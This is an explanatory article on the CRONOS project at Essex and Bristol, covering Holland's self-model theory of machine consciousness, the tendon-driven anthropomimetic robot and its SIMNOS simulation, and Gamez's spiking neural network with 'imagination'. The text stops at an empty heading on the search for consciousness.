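# CRONOS: the British project to build a conscious robot, 2004–2007

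## What was CRONOS, and why might a self-model make a robot conscious?

CRONOS was a British research project that set out to build a robot with some potential for consciousness. It ran from 2004 to 2007 at the universities of Essex and Bristol under Owen Holland, a computer scientist at Essex, and Tom Troscianko, a Bristol psychologist who studied vision in primates. The team's robot, also called CRONOS, was human-sized and had artificial bones, muscles and tendons. The work belongs to machine consciousness, the field in which researchers model consciousness in machines or try to build machines that have it. Modelling consciousness is fairly uncontroversial. Claiming to build a conscious machine is more controversial because the claim concerns phenomenal consciousness, which means having experiences and not only behaving or processing information as a conscious being does.

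The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funding body, paid for the project from its Adventure Fund for unusually risky research. According to Industrial Robot's *Ground-breaking research to develop “conscious” robot* (2004), the grant was £493,290, and only 13 of almost 700 applications succeeded. Holland said at the launch that there was "quite a high risk of failure", but he expected the team to learn about human-like vision and build better robots whether or not they detected any consciousness. At Essex he worked with David Gamez and with Rob Knight, who built the robot. Troscianko, Iain Gilchrist and Ben Vincent at Bristol worked on the visual parts of its "brain". The project started on 1 April 2004. Conscious Robots' *CRONOS Project* says it ended in April 2007, but Gamez (2008), in *Progress in machine consciousness*, says July.

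Machine consciousness was a young field. The earliest meetings Gamez lists date from 2001, and Holland helped to organise one of them, a workshop at the Banbury Center on Long Island. The programme, the Swartz Foundation's *Can a Machine Be Conscious?* (2001), included philosophers such as David Chalmers, neuroscientists such as Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi, and a few engineers. In his *Editorial Introduction* (2003) to the resulting papers, Holland recalls that Koch closed the meeting by asking who now thought a machine could be conscious, and all but one person raised a hand. Nobody had taken a vote at the start, so it is unclear whether the discussion changed any minds.

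A few other projects were under way. Rodney Cotterill's CyberChild was a simulated infant with a neural network modelled on the anatomy of the brain. It could survive only by communicating its needs to a human operator. IDA, a program for assigning US Navy sailors to their duties, followed global workspace theory, which equates consciousness with the broadcasting of selected information to many separate processes. Cog, a humanoid torso that Rodney Brooks and colleagues built, could perform many individual human behaviours, but they interfered with one another when run together. The project had effectively stopped by the time Gamez wrote. Gamez counts CRONOS among the few large projects with funding explicitly for machine consciousness.

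### Why an agent would need a model of itself

The theory behind CRONOS starts from a 1943 remark by the psychologist Kenneth Craik that an organism could behave intelligently if it carried in its head a small-scale model of the outside world and of its own possible actions. It could try an action in the model before performing it. A robot facing a gap in a fence, for example, could simulate squeezing through, find that its shoulders would get stuck, and go round instead.

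Holland's 2004 lecture *Computation, cognition, and control* gives the fullest step-by-step version of the argument. He considers an animal or robot that has to carry out a task in a world that is complex, changing, hostile and sometimes unfamiliar. No designer can program a response to every situation it might meet, and the agent cannot learn by experience what every action leads to in every situation. But it may be able to learn enough to predict the results of actions it has never tried, judge how far each result would serve the task, and pick a reasonably good action. One way to predict the results is to run a simulation. Holland calls the structure that makes the predictions an internal model, by which he means a working model that takes a state of the world and an action and produces a likely consequence.

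Unless the simulated outcome happens to be the goal itself, an agent can't choose an action by prediction alone. It also has to evaluate, store and compare outcomes, which Holland admits is much more complex. But the agent only has to do better than a rival that reacts without simulating, after accounting for the time and energy that simulation uses. It doesn't have to search every possibility or calculate perfectly.

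An embodied agent can act on the world only through its body, and the world can help or hinder the task only by affecting that body, so the simulation has to cover both body and world. Holland asks whether a single model should do this. The body is always present, changes slowly and moves mostly on command, while the surroundings are only partly available and may contain unknown objects in unknown places. With separate models, an agent entering a new place can keep what it has learned about its body and relearn only the place. Holland also cites human evidence, including a patient born without arms who had vivid phantom arms from early childhood, which suggests that some of the brain's model of the body is innate. In a chapter of *The Future of Embodied Artificial Intelligence*, Holland (2004) concludes that an embodied agent is likely to need separate but interacting models of body and world.

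Up to this point the argument is about engineering, and many roboticists of the time disputed it on those grounds. Behaviour-based robotics, the school that Brooks led, had generally rejected internal models and relied on direct links from sensing to action. Holland's own lecture includes an example that favours this school, in which robots have the task of gathering scattered objects into one pile and follow three fixed rules: turn away from walls and other robots, back off when pushing more than three objects, and otherwise go straight. The task seems to require some representation of the pile, and the demonstration was meant to cast doubt on that.

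Later theory gives more support to Holland's view of world models. *What Capable Agents Must Know*, written about two decades later, reports a proof that agents which see only part of their surroundings must contain a world model to perform well across a suitable range of tasks. It also notes that no such theorem can show that an agent must distinguish internal states which its goals never test. This matters for the second half of Holland's argument, because a split between self and world would emerge only where the tasks reward it, and a designer who wants one may have to build it in.

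### From the self-model to consciousness

Nothing so far requires that the agent feel anything. Holland and Rod Goodman, an engineer at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), first made the link to consciousness in the abstract of a talk at Banbury, *(Autonomous robots) +(Dynamic environment) +(Intelligent control) =Consciousness?*. They observed that the animals people suspect of being conscious tend to be the intelligent ones. By analogy with engineered systems, they reasoned that the most intelligent controllers in animals must be predictive ones that build and adapt models, so something in the structure of such controllers may make consciousness possible. They proposed to start with a simple robot in a simple environment, make the environment steadily harder, increase the robot's powers of modelling to match, and watch its internal workings for signs of consciousness. At some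 stage the demands would split the robot's model into two linked parts, one of the world and one of the robot itself. They speculated that this self-model would turn out to be a conscious entity.

This argument is weak because a correlation between intelligence and suspected consciousness in animals does not show which feature of an intelligent controller matters for consciousness, if any does. Holland looked for support in neurology and philosophy.

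The neurologist Antonio Damasio had argued in *The Feeling of What Happens* (1999) that consciousness is rooted in the way the brain represents its own organism. Drawing on a review by Douglas Watt, Holland says in his lecture that, on this account, the brain has to represent the object, a basic self and the interaction between them. This closely fits the two-model architecture. An agent that simulates its hand closing on a cup has a model of the cup, a model of the hand and a process that couples the two. Damasio's account thus gives Holland a reason, independent of robotics, to look for consciousness in the coupling of the models. However, the fit is only a parallel between two descriptions, and a robot could have the coupling for purely practical reasons.

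Holland took from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger an explanation of why a self-model might seem to itself to be somebody. Metzinger holds that selves do not exist in the world, and that what people call the self is the content of a model the brain constructs. He calls this model transparent, meaning that the system cannot recognise it as a model and so takes the model to be itself. A person reaching for a cup, for example, is aware of a hand, not of a representation of one. A robot that stores a labelled diagram of its limbs also has a self-model, but the model is not transparent if the robot's other processes treat the diagram as a diagram. Metzinger compares having a transparent self-model to total immersion in virtual reality, except that the user is virtual too.

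From these ideas, Holland draws the hypothesis that in humans, and possibly some animals, the internal model of the agent is conscious and the agent itself is not. The agent model and the world model both need constant updating to predict accurately, even when no planning is going on. The contents of consciousness would then be the effects on the agent model of its own dynamics, direct updates about the body, and changes in the world model to which it is coupled. The agent model does not control the body. When an arm moves, a controller elsewhere has issued the command, and the agent model receives the update and attributes the movement to its own agency.

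All of this is conjecture, and Holland called the link to consciousness a speculation in the 2004 chapter. His *A Strongly Embodied Approach to Machine Consciousness* (2007), written when the robot existed, makes a more modest claim. It proposes that the agent's internal model might be transparent in Metzinger's sense, and so might offer a "useful analogue of a conscious entity", though such an analogue need not be conscious.

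The Banbury participants ran into this difficulty every day, according to *Banbury Bound, or Can a machine be conscious?* by Dietrich, a philosopher who was there. Whatever mechanism a speaker proposed, the others could imagine a computer that had it and felt nothing. The exceptions were proposals, selfhood among them, that were as mysterious as consciousness itself. Holland's self-model is open to the objection because it is well specified, so anyone can imagine the two models exchanging updates without any experience. Dietrich thought this would happen even with the correct mechanism, because the intuition comes from being conscious and no physical explanation will ever dislodge it. If so, the objection does not refute Holland, but it leaves no obvious way to show that he is right. Holland says "I don't know" in his lecture when he considers how anyone would know whether the robot was conscious,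 and he points to lists of criteria that other researchers had begun to draw up.

The lecture ends with a passage opposing attempts to build conscious machines. Metzinger, who supplied the idea of transparency, argues in *Being No One* (2003) that suffering begins with conscious self-models, because a system that has one must treat its failures and conflicts as its own. He concludes that serious academic research should ban attempts to create such models artificially. Holland displayed the passage and went ahead with the project. He was still confident more than a decade later, when Conscious Entities' *Building consciousness* (2017) described a short video in which he predicts that anyone under thirty will meet a conscious robot.

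### A first test with a simulated robot

Before CRONOS, Holland and Goodman tried out internal models on a very small scale. In *Robots with internal models* (2003), they declined to define consciousness because they thought a premature definition would mislead, and described themselves as engineers who would like to build a conscious machine. Their robot was a simulated Khepera, a small round vehicle with two driven wheels and a ring of distance sensors. They programmed it to follow walls and avoid obstacles, and it built a model from what it sensed and did as it moved.

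For this they used the Adaptive Resource-Allocating Vector Quantizer (ARAVQ), an algorithm by Fredrik Linåker and Lars Niklasson. It exploits the fact that a robot's readings hardly change for long stretches. Along a straight wall, the distance to the wall and the speed of the wheels stay about the same, so there is no need to store every reading. In Linåker and Niklasson's set-up, each time step yields ten numbers, eight from the distance sensors and two from the motors. The algorithm keeps the last few sets of readings in a buffer and computes their average. That average becomes a new category, or "concept", if it passes two tests. The recent readings must lie close to it, which shows that the situation is stable, and it must fit them clearly better than any existing concept does, which shows that the situation is new. Linåker and Niklasson, in *Sensory Flow Segmentation using a Resource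 Allocating Vector Quantizer*, an earlier version of the method, combine the tests in one condition:

*d*(average) ≤ min(*ε*, *d*(concepts) − *δ*)

Here *d*(average) is the mean distance of the buffered readings from their own average, and *d*(concepts) is their mean distance from the nearest existing concept. The threshold *ε* sets how steady the readings must be, and *δ* sets how large an improvement the new concept must bring. The algorithm then labels each moment with the concept nearest to the current average.

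*Unsupervised On-line Data Reduction for Memorisation and Learning in Mobile Robotics* (Linåker, 2003) illustrates this with a noisy signal that hovers around 0.3 and jumps to 0.7 at step 50. The algorithm forms one concept near 0.3 at step 5 and another at 0.678 at about step 55, which it adjusts to 0.697 by step 100. When Linåker ran a wall-following Khepera through two simulated rooms joined by a corridor, the algorithm formed three concepts within the first lap of about 1,900 steps. To a human observer, these correspond to wall, corridor and corner, though nobody had given the program those labels or the number of concepts to find.

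A run then shrinks to a list of concepts with repeat counts. Suppose, with invented figures, that a robot travels for 200 steps and stores this:

wall × 60, corner × 8, wall × 40, corridor × 30, wall × 54, corner × 8

The raw record would take 2,000 numbers, ten for each step. The coded record takes 42: six labels, six counts and the ten numbers that define each of the three concepts. The coding loses detail, since it records all 60 steps along the first wall as identical.

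Because each concept consists of typical sensor and motor values, the coding also works in reverse, which Linåker and Niklasson call inversion. To draw the map inside the robot, one starts at an arbitrary point and takes the first entry, "wall × 60". The motor values for "wall" give two nearly equal wheel speeds, so the drawn robot moves straight ahead for 60 steps, and at each step one marks an obstacle at the distance that the stored sensor values imply. The wheel speeds for "corner × 8" are unequal, so the path turns for 8 steps. The completed list produces a rough outline of the rooms. Inversion appealed to Holland and Goodman because they wanted to inspect a robot's internal model directly instead of guessing at it from behaviour.

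Holland and Goodman then examined what the model could do. According to Gamez, it could control the simulated robot accurately, cope with new or incomplete data, detect anomalies and inform decisions. The experiment shows that a very simple system can form a useful internal model from its own experience. However, the method has limits that matter for anything more ambitious. It needs readings that hold steady between abrupt changes, and Linåker notes that it would fail in a gradually widening corridor without extra processing. Each concept also combines what the robot senses with what it does. The system therefore had a single record of the robot in its surroundings and no separate model of the robot, so the experiment did not test the split between robot and surroundings on which the theory of consciousness depends. Holland and Goodman did not claim that the system was conscious.

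The philosopher Catherine Legg was disappointed all the same when she reviewed the book in which the experiment appeared. In *Machine Consciousness* (2004), she remarks that the idea of a robot including itself in its model of the world is hardly new. Her main complaint is that Holland and Goodman set out a plan for a succession of robots with increasingly sophisticated models, but seem only to have run ARAVQ simulations at Caltech. The criticism is fair, and CRONOS was the attempt to answer it with a physical machine, though the plan was not quite the same. Holland and Goodman had meant to start simple and let harder environments force a self-model to develop. The CRONOS team instead went straight to one very complicated robot and gave it a ready-made model of itself, the simulation SIMNOS, so they could no longer see whether a self-model would split off unprompted.

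Holland gave the robot a human-like body because he wanted it to acquire a self-model similar to a human one, but he doubted whether a body was enough. In the abstract of a talk, *Could We Build a Conscious Robot?* (NASA, 2006), he points out that the project covered a single robot, with no plans for it to meet people or other robots like itself. He asks whether such a robot, without language or any social life, could ever achieve a consciousness we could understand. The neuroscientist Wolf Singer, interviewed by Evans-Pughe for *I think, therefore…* (2009), similarly suspected that a conscious machine might result only from an upbringing in a social and cultural environment like the human one. In his abstract, Holland also raises a second doubt, which relates to the engineering argument. If a robot can plan well with models of itself and its world, it is unclear what it would gain by being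 conscious as well.

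## How was the robot built, and what did its human-like body do?

If a self-model might support consciousness, the CRONOS team had to decide what sort of body the model should represent. Holland and Knight (2006), in *The Anthropomimetic Principle*, chose a human-like one "for want of any better information", since human consciousness is the only kind anyone knows about reliably. This is a reason to start from the human body, but it doesn't show which of the body's features matter. The team copied the skeleton and the muscles. Tom Ziemke, in a chapter of the 2007 book on artificial consciousness to which Holland's team also contributed, argued that the body shapes the self through the way a living organism builds and regulates itself. If he is right, plastic bones and electric muscles copy the wrong features. Aleksander, Awret and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing Artificial Consciousness*,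 a collective review of the book, object that Ziemke's view seems to rule out every conscious machine that is not biological.

In his doctoral thesis, *The Development and Analysis of Conscious Machines*, Gamez (2008) adds a more practical reason for the design: a realistic body supplies realistic training data for neural networks modelled on the brain.

Holland and Knight counted about 70 major humanoid projects around the world, almost all of which had produced conventional robots that fit inside a human outline. They did not object to this, because a robot that helps in the home or repairs spacecraft may need only the outward shape. They proposed the word "anthropomimetic" for a robot that also copies the body's inner structure.

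In a note in the Science Museum Group's *CRONOS/ECCE1, the first anthropomimetic robot*, Holland recalls that his part was to have the idea, find the money and ask Knight whether he could build the robot. After that, he writes, "CRONOS was essentially Rob's creation". According to the website of the successor project, ECCEROBOT, CRONOS stands for Conscious Robot (Or Near Offer) System.

### Bones and muscles

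Holland and Knight first built a test model from scrap wood, wire and elastic, based on drawings in *Gray's Anatomy* and similar textbooks, according to the Science Museum Group's *Prototype of the CRONOS/ECCE1 robot*. They then copied the human skeleton at life size as closely as they could, with passive elastic cords in place of muscles, and only afterwards looked for a way to power it.

The bones were a problem in themselves. The links of an ordinary robot only have to be rigid, light and clear of one another. A human bone also gives the tendons somewhere to attach, and often a surface to slide over, and the point of attachment determines how a muscle's leverage changes as the joint moves. Machining dozens of such shapes would have been slow and expensive. Knight used Polymorph, a tough plastic that softens at 60 °C, for example in hot water, and sets again at about 30 °C. He could mould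 it by hand, reheat it to correct a mistake, and stiffen it with wire or metal rods. To make a ball-and-socket joint, he moulded the soft plastic around a metal sphere on a rod. Polymorph shrinks slightly as it cools, which makes the joint tight. (The museum's catalogue lists "3D printed plastics", which does not match this account.)

An early trial knee closely copies the human joint. When the leg is straight, two chrome balls in the upper half of the joint rest in moulded cups and partly lock it. As the knee bends, the load shifts and the joint begins to roll. Holland and Knight concede that such a knee may be worse than an engineered one in many respects, but they preferred it because it better represents the control problem the brain has to solve.

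Muscles can only pull, so most joints need opposing muscles, and the joint settles where their forces balance the load. Muscles and tendons are also elastic, so the joint gives when something pushes it. Robot motors are usually stiff, which makes them precise but means a collision can damage the gears or hurt a bystander. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had developed a compromise, the series-elastic actuator, in which a motor pulls its load through a spring. Their version was too expensive, large and heavy for a life-size torso that would need at least forty powered degrees of freedom, so Knight built a cheap one from electric screwdriver motors.

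Each motor winds braided kite line onto a spindle 10 mm across. The line pulls on a length of marine shock cord, which has a rubber core, and the far end of the cord pulls on the bone through more line. A screwdriver motor produces a torque of about 3 newton metres (Nm). The pull on the line is the torque divided by the radius of the spindle, so in the ideal case it is

3 Nm ÷ 0.005 m = 600 newtons (N)

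Holland and Knight report tensions above 520 N, roughly the weight of a 53 kg person, and the difference is about what one would expect from friction and other losses. Overdriving a better motor produced about 860 N, not far below the roughly 1,000 N they wanted from the strongest muscles. The motors drew up to 20 amperes. At that rate a 7 ampere-hour battery pack would last about 21 minutes, though a muscle seldom has to pull at full strength for long.

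### The layout of the body

CRONOS had an upper body but no legs. The first working prototype had a torso, a head and one arm. For the second, Knight simplified the shoulder, which improved the arm in almost every respect but restricted its vertical movement. He also moulded two strands of kite line into each finger, because the plastic hinges of the first hand had sometimes broken.

The neck is much longer than a human's. In the prototype it has four long vertebrae, partly because a faithful copy would have left no room for the motors and tendons. The extra length also lets the head crane around an object, which was necessary because the robot's hand could not turn the object over.

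The robot has one eye, in the middle of its head, which greatly simplifies image processing. Holland and Knight defend the choice by arguing that around 20% of people do not fuse the images from their two eyes, yet perform normally on visual tasks. Gamez puts the figure at 2–4%. The defence works with either figure, because it depends only on how well such people see. Three small servo motors pan, tilt and rotate the eyeball, a job done by six muscles in a human.

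With one arm fitted, the second prototype had 28 powered degrees of freedom:

| Part of the body | Actuators |
|---|---|
| Eye | 3 servos |
| Head and neck | 2 servos, 4 motors |
| Shoulder | 7 motors, one of which (the biceps) also bends the elbow |
| Elbow | 2 motors |
| Wrist | 4 motors |
| Hand | 1 motor, which closes the grip |
| Waist | 5 motors |

These figures for degrees of freedom are really counts of actuators. Bending the neck left and right, for example, counts as two degrees of freedom because the motor that pulls one way cannot push the other way. A second arm and hand would add 14 more and bring the total to 42, the number that Marques, Knight and colleagues give for CRONOS two years later in *An anthropomimetic robot with imagination* (2008).

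### How it moved

Even with the power off, shaking the robot's hand moved its whole skeleton. When someone pushed the arm down, the elbow bent, the shoulder moved and the spine flexed and twisted, because dozens of stretched cords held the structure together and passed the force along.

The robot's own movements spread through the body in the same way. When a motor moved a single joint, even jerkily, the rest of the body shifted with it, and the result looked like one fluid movement. Holland and Knight write that all observers to date had found it very natural and "biological looking". They call the effect passive coordination because it comes from the mechanics of the skeleton and cords, not from a controller. CRONOS moved this way without using a self-model, so its lifelike movement was not evidence that it had one.

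They also repeated a movement with a weight in the robot's hand. They sent the motors the same command as before and made no corrections during the movement, a method called open-loop control. The movement looked just as natural, but the arm followed a different path and stopped in a different place.

A simplified elbow shows why. Suppose that two identical cords of stiffness *k* pull on opposite sides of the joint, each at a distance *r* from its centre. The motors have wound in lengths *x*₁ on the bending side and *x*₂ on the straightening side, and a load pulls the forearm down with torque *τ*. The forces balance when the elbow has bent by the angle

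*θ* = (*x*₁ − *x*₂) / (2*r*) − *τ* / (2*kr*²)

The first term is the position the motors set, and the second is the sag. If *k* were 5,000 N per metre and *r* were 3 cm (both invented figures), a 1 kg weight 30 cm from the elbow would exert about 2.9 Nm on a level forearm and make it sag by about 19 degrees. With a stiff motor in the joint, the sag would be close to zero.

Tightening both cords by the same amount does not stiffen the joint, because neither *x*₁ − *x*₂ nor *k* changes. People can brace an arm by tensing opposing muscles, which become stiffer under tension. The shock cord in CRONOS has almost constant stiffness, so the robot could not do this. Marques, Jäntsch and colleagues point out this limitation in *ECCE1*, where they describe the refurbished robot, but they did not yet know how much it mattered.

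### Why such a body calls for prediction

To put the loaded arm in the right place, the controller has to allow for the weight in advance, which is called feedforward compensation. In the example, it would have to increase *x*₁ − *x*₂ by about 2 cm. Feedback control starts to correct an error only after the sensors have registered it. Holland and Knight doubted that purely reactive control would succeed and expected almost any movement to need feedforward, which they called "a somewhat daunting prospect". The real calculation is far harder than for a single elbow, because a weight in the hand also loads the shoulder and spine, and each joint that yields changes the load on the others.

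A controller can cancel the effect of a load beforehand only if something in it predicts that effect. Such a predictor is called a forward model, which is one kind of internal model. Gamez notes that Rick Grush and Holk Cruse had each proposed the nervous system's use of such models as a key factor underpinning consciousness. A human-like body thus creates a practical need for the kind of prediction on which Holland's theory relies, whereas a stiff robot in a predictable setting can often do without it. But the need is modest, since even the formula for the elbow is a small forward model. That formula is not a self, because predicting how far an arm will sag does not require the agent to represent the arm as its own.

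It is also uncertain how much prediction is needed to control the body. *Controlling an Anthropomimetic Robot* (Marques, Newcombe and Holland, 2007) used the simulated copy of CRONOS to test two simple feedforward methods for holding the arm steady as the load changed. Adding a feedback controller considerably reduced the lasting error, so reacting to errors was more useful than the 2006 paper might suggest, at least for holding the arm still.

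A group at the University of Tokyo that had built similar tendon-driven robots found it very hard to make a precise computer model of the body, because tendons rub against bones and stretch, and sensors drift from day to day. *Challenge to Design and Control of more Humanlike Tendon-Driven Musculoskeletal Humanoids* (Nakanishi, 2011) describes how the group instead used reflex-like responses to the sensors, or let the robot learn by trial and error. One robot learned to pedal this way, adjusting the tension in 16 leg muscles according to the pressure on the pedals. A complicated body can therefore do some things without a detailed model of itself. But the robot had to relearn its settings every time, and an experimenter had to choose which settings it should learn for each task. Holland's case for internal models concerns agents that cope with unfamiliar situations, which pedalling does not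 test.

The flexible body caused the most trouble for vision. The first stage of image processing in CRONOS imitated the human retina, which has densely packed receptors at its centre and few at the edges, so the robot had to point its eye accurately at whatever it was examining. But the eye sat at the far end of a structure that shook whenever a load changed. The first camera spread 640 pixels over a 25-degree field of view, so a one-degree wobble would have shifted the picture by about 26 pixels. The team ordered an inertial sensor to do the job of the balance organs in the inner ear. Holland and Knight partly welcomed the difficulty. They reasoned that the human brain must have solved the same problem, and that working on the robot would push them to solve it too, perhaps in the same way.

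They had not solved it when they wrote, and they admit to being "no closer to solving any of these problems" than at the start. Their account of the robot's behaviour is qualitative, with no measured trajectories and no side-by-side trial against a conventional robot. Two years later Marques, Knight and colleagues still described CRONOS as very difficult to control. Holland nevertheless counted the robot as the project's unexpected success. He joked to Evans-Pughe that it was like sending a rocket to the Moon and discovering Teflon for frying pans.

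### Was it the first anthropomimetic robot?

ECCEROBOT's website calls CRONOS the first anthropomimetic robot torso, and the Science Museum Group's title calls it the first anthropomimetic robot. The museum's description more cautiously calls it "one of the first robots built with a human-like body structure". Aleksander and colleagues write only that people "touted" it as the first.

The Tokyo group has a strong claim to have built such a robot first. In *Building Spined Muscle-Tendon Humanoid*, Inaba, Mizuuchi and colleagues (2001) presented a whole-body robot with a flexible spine and artificial muscles and tendons throughout. The same laboratory's successor, Kotaro, appeared at the 2005 World Expo in Japan, around the time Knight was building CRONOS. Mizuuchi's *A Musculoskeletal Flexible-Spine Humanoid Kotaro* (2006) describes a robot with about 90 motors, legs, a collarbone, shoulder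 blades, and a spine with silicone discs between the vertebrae and springs for ligaments. In several respects Kotaro was a fuller copy of the human body than CRONOS, whose first shoulder had no shoulder blade. Holland and Knight mention one other robot with a working shoulder blade, but they left the reference blank. They also apply their new word to an earlier art project that aimed to build a life-size humanoid with a full skeleton and pneumatic muscles.

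CRONOS differed from Kotaro in size and strength. Kotaro was 130 cm tall, and Nakanishi reports that its small muscle units could pull continuously with at most 5 kilograms-force, or about 49 N. The 520 N figure for CRONOS is much higher, but the two are not strictly comparable because Holland and Knight do not say how long a motor could sustain that force.

In the *ECCE1* paper, Marques and colleagues from Holland's team later drew two other distinctions. They wrote that the Tokyo robots served practical robotics rather than the study of human movement and cognition, and that they had found no mention of muscles spanning more than one joint. The first point fits Kotaro, which Mizuuchi presents as a step towards safe and versatile household robots, but Inaba and colleagues built their 2001 machine for "studying humanoid brain systems". The second point is mistaken, because Mizuuchi discusses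 such muscles, and some of Kotaro's cross two joints, running from the pelvis past the lowest vertebra to the next one up.

Holland and Knight eventually conceded most of this. *Toward Anthropomimetic Robotics* (Wittmeier, Alessandro and colleagues, 2013), which they co-wrote, describes the approach as "not entirely new" and names three of the Tokyo robots. Earlier robots had human-like skeletons and artificial muscles. CRONOS was the first robot whose makers called it "anthropomimetic", and it may have been the first with such a body to come out of research on machine consciousness.

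## How did the robot's simulation of itself work, and was any consciousness found?

Richard Newcombe, a researcher at Essex, created SIMNOS, the simulation that was to serve as the robot's self-model. He used a physics engine, software that calculates how solid objects move and collide. Where possible, he replaced the hand-moulded bones with simple shapes, often cylinders with the same dimensions and distribution of mass. He replaced the motors and shock cord with springs, damped enough to reproduce the slight overshoot of the real limbs. SIMNOS has 41 muscles and outputs their lengths, 25 joint angles and the view from one or two simulated eyes. In Gamez's qualitative judgement, it moved as fluidly as CRONOS and posed comparable control problems.

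A robot that tries out actions in a simulation needs the simulation to be fast. The team tested its speed by dropping a new sphere onto the simulated robot's table at each of 3,000 time steps, which steadily increased the number of objects colliding with the robot and each other. An ordinary computer could run the simulation in real time with 300 objects, provided that each step covered more than a fiftieth of a second. Even at that speed, a robot that compared ten two-second movements would have to wait twenty seconds before it acted.

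Holland wanted SIMNOS to be a model inside CRONOS that the robot could consult before acting. Gamez used it in place of CRONOS, as a virtual body for a neural network to control.

### SIMNOS as a self-model

Holland planned a loop that began with the robot's camera. Software would apply simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), in which a moving robot maps its surroundings while working out its own position. The results would keep SIMNOS and its simulated world matched to the real robot and world. SIMNOS would then try out possible actions offline, and CRONOS would carry out the chosen one.

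SIMNOS keeps the body separate from its surroundings, as Holland's theory requires, whereas the Khepera experiment used a single record for both. But because the model was ready-made, even a perfect run of the loop would show only that an accurate self-model helps a robot choose actions. It would not make the model transparent in Metzinger's sense, because the planning software would be using SIMNOS as a simulator.

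Hugo Marques, one of Holland's doctoral students, worked on the part of the loop in which the robot tries out actions. Marques, Holland and Newcombe define functional imagination in *A Modelling Framework for Functional Imagination* as an embodied agent's ability to simulate its own behaviour, predict what it would sense, and benefit from doing so. A robot that ignored the results of its simulations would not qualify. They describe a test in which a simulated robot tries out actions in a simulation of its own. They also argue that faults in such a system could produce effects resembling some human disorders.

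The approach starts from evidence that people imagine using much of the same sensory and motor machinery they use to perceive and act. A robot that imagines this way needs something to turn an imagined motor command into an imagined sensation. SIMNOS could do this by drawing the scene that would follow an action, which the robot's visual system could then assess. In *An anthropomimetic robot with imagination*, Marques, Knight and colleagues (2008) report a demonstration in which the real CRONOS had to knock down an object on a table. The robot tried actions in SIMNOS until it found a suitable one, and then performed it.

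This is the closest the team came to Holland's loop. The short account gives no success rate and no comparison with a robot that acted without simulating, so it is hard to tell how much the simulation helped. Knocking something over also requires little precision, so a slightly inaccurate swing may still succeed. Marques and colleagues also do not explain how SIMNOS obtained the object's position, which Holland had intended to get from SLAM.

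Holland told Evans-Pughe in 2009 that building the infrastructure had taken most of the project. The team had hoped to let the finished system run and see what it preferred to do, but "we have only just reached that stage", he said, a year after the official end. The system did not yet run reliably with CRONOS moving around freely. Once it did, Holland expected "another mountain of engineering work" on the structures that would make up SIMNOS's ideas of itself. He thought episodic memory, the memory of particular past events, would be especially important, and *Functional embodied imagination and episodic memory* (Holland and Marques, 2009) considered how to add it. The project therefore ended before anyone could watch the complete system for signs of consciousness.

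The loop also depended on vision, which was the Bristol group's side of the project. The plan was to drive both CRONOS and SIMNOS with a visual system modelled on the human brain, but the Essex accounts contain little about the results. Bristol research had some influence on Gamez, who cites work by John Findlay and Iain Gilchrist on active vision, the study of how eye movements contribute to seeing, as one reason for choosing an eye-movement task. The vision in his network was very basic because detailed perception was not a priority.

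### A neural network with "imagination"

Gamez instead built a network of simulated neurons to move SIMNOS's eye, then worked out what three existing theories predicted about the network's consciousness. He had wanted to test the network on CRONOS too, but the robot's software interface was not ready in time.

In his review of the field, Gamez divides machine consciousness into four areas:

- **MC1:** machines that behave in ways associated with consciousness
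- **MC2:** machines with cognitive characteristics associated with consciousness, such as imagination or emotion
- **MC3:** machines with an architecture that someone claims is a cause or correlate of human consciousness
- **MC4:** machines that are phenomenally conscious

A machine can belong to one area without the others. For example, a huge table of ready-made responses could produce MC1 behaviour without any imagination. Gamez designed his network to produce MC1 behaviour by MC2 means, then analysed it for MC4.

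The network has 17,544 neurons and 698,625 connections. Each neuron adds up the spikes it receives and fires its own spike if the total, which gradually leaks away, passes a threshold. Gamez found no existing simulator that suited both the network and SIMNOS, so he wrote SpikeStream, which can handle up to 100,000 neurons.

SIMNOS works with numbers and the network works with spikes, so Newcombe devised a way to convert one into the other. A group of neurons shares the range of each quantity, such as the length of a muscle, and each neuron has a preferred value. Gamez used five neurons per muscle, which puts the preferred values at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 on a scale from shortest to longest. If the actual value is *v* and a neuron's preferred value is *μ*, its probability of firing at a given step is, in the simplest case,

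*p* = exp(−(*v* − *μ*)² / 2*σ*²)

where *σ* is 1/12 for five neurons. At a length of 0.5, the middle neuron fires at every step and its neighbours about once in a hundred. At 0.6, the middle neuron fires about half the time and the neuron at 0.75 about a fifth of the time. The conversion back to a length weights each preferred value by how often its neuron has recently fired.

Gamez put a red cube and a blue cube in front of SIMNOS so that the eye could see only one at a time. During training, the network moved the eye at random among 25 positions. It also sent a copy of each command to two "sensorimotor" layers, one for red and one for blue. A built-in delay made the copy arrive together with the view from the new position, and a learning rule strengthened the connections between the command and whatever patch of colour was active. After 50,000 steps, or 50 seconds of simulated time, the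 network had learned what the eye would see from most positions. A command alone could then activate the expected patch of colour, which Gamez calls imagination.

Two layers of 25 neurons each control when the network imagines. Red input activates one layer, Emotion, which keeps itself active until blue input turns it off. While Emotion is active, it suppresses the other layer, Inhibition. Once Emotion is off, Inhibition becomes active and blocks input from the eye and commands to its muscles. The network continues to select positions at random, but the eye stays still and only the sensorimotor layers respond. When a selected position produces imagined red, Emotion becomes active again, the block ends and the eye moves.

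In one recorded run, a blue object came into view at step 13,503, and the network went offline soon after step 13,520. It imagined a blue patch at step 13,745 and a red one at step 13,945. Twenty-one steps later, it was looking at a real red object. The episode took less than half a second of simulated time, but many other searches took more than five seconds because the network chose positions blindly.

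Gamez tested the imagination by disconnecting the sensorimotor layers from the eye and comparing the patterns they produced with what the eye was seeing. The two were reasonably close on visual inspection, but the imagined patches were often too large, several sometimes appeared at once, and some appeared when the real object was just out of view.

For the behaviour test, Gamez ran the network five times for 100,000 steps before training, with Emotion and Inhibition disabled, and five times for 100,000 steps after training, with everything connected. Activity in the part of the input layer that responds to blue fell substantially. However, Inhibition silences the input layer whenever the network is imagining, even if the eye is still pointing at the blue cube, so some of the reduction must have come from shutting out the view rather than looking elsewhere. Gamez acknowledges that the eye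 stays on the blue object, and doubts that the network would do better than a simple reflex that turned the eye away at random. He expects imagination to have an advantage only when there are many blue objects, because a random movement would then probably land on another one.

The tests support a modest claim under MC1 and MC2. The network can predict roughly what it will see and use the prediction to choose a movement, but the experiment does not show that it needs the prediction to make that choice.

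### The search for consciousness

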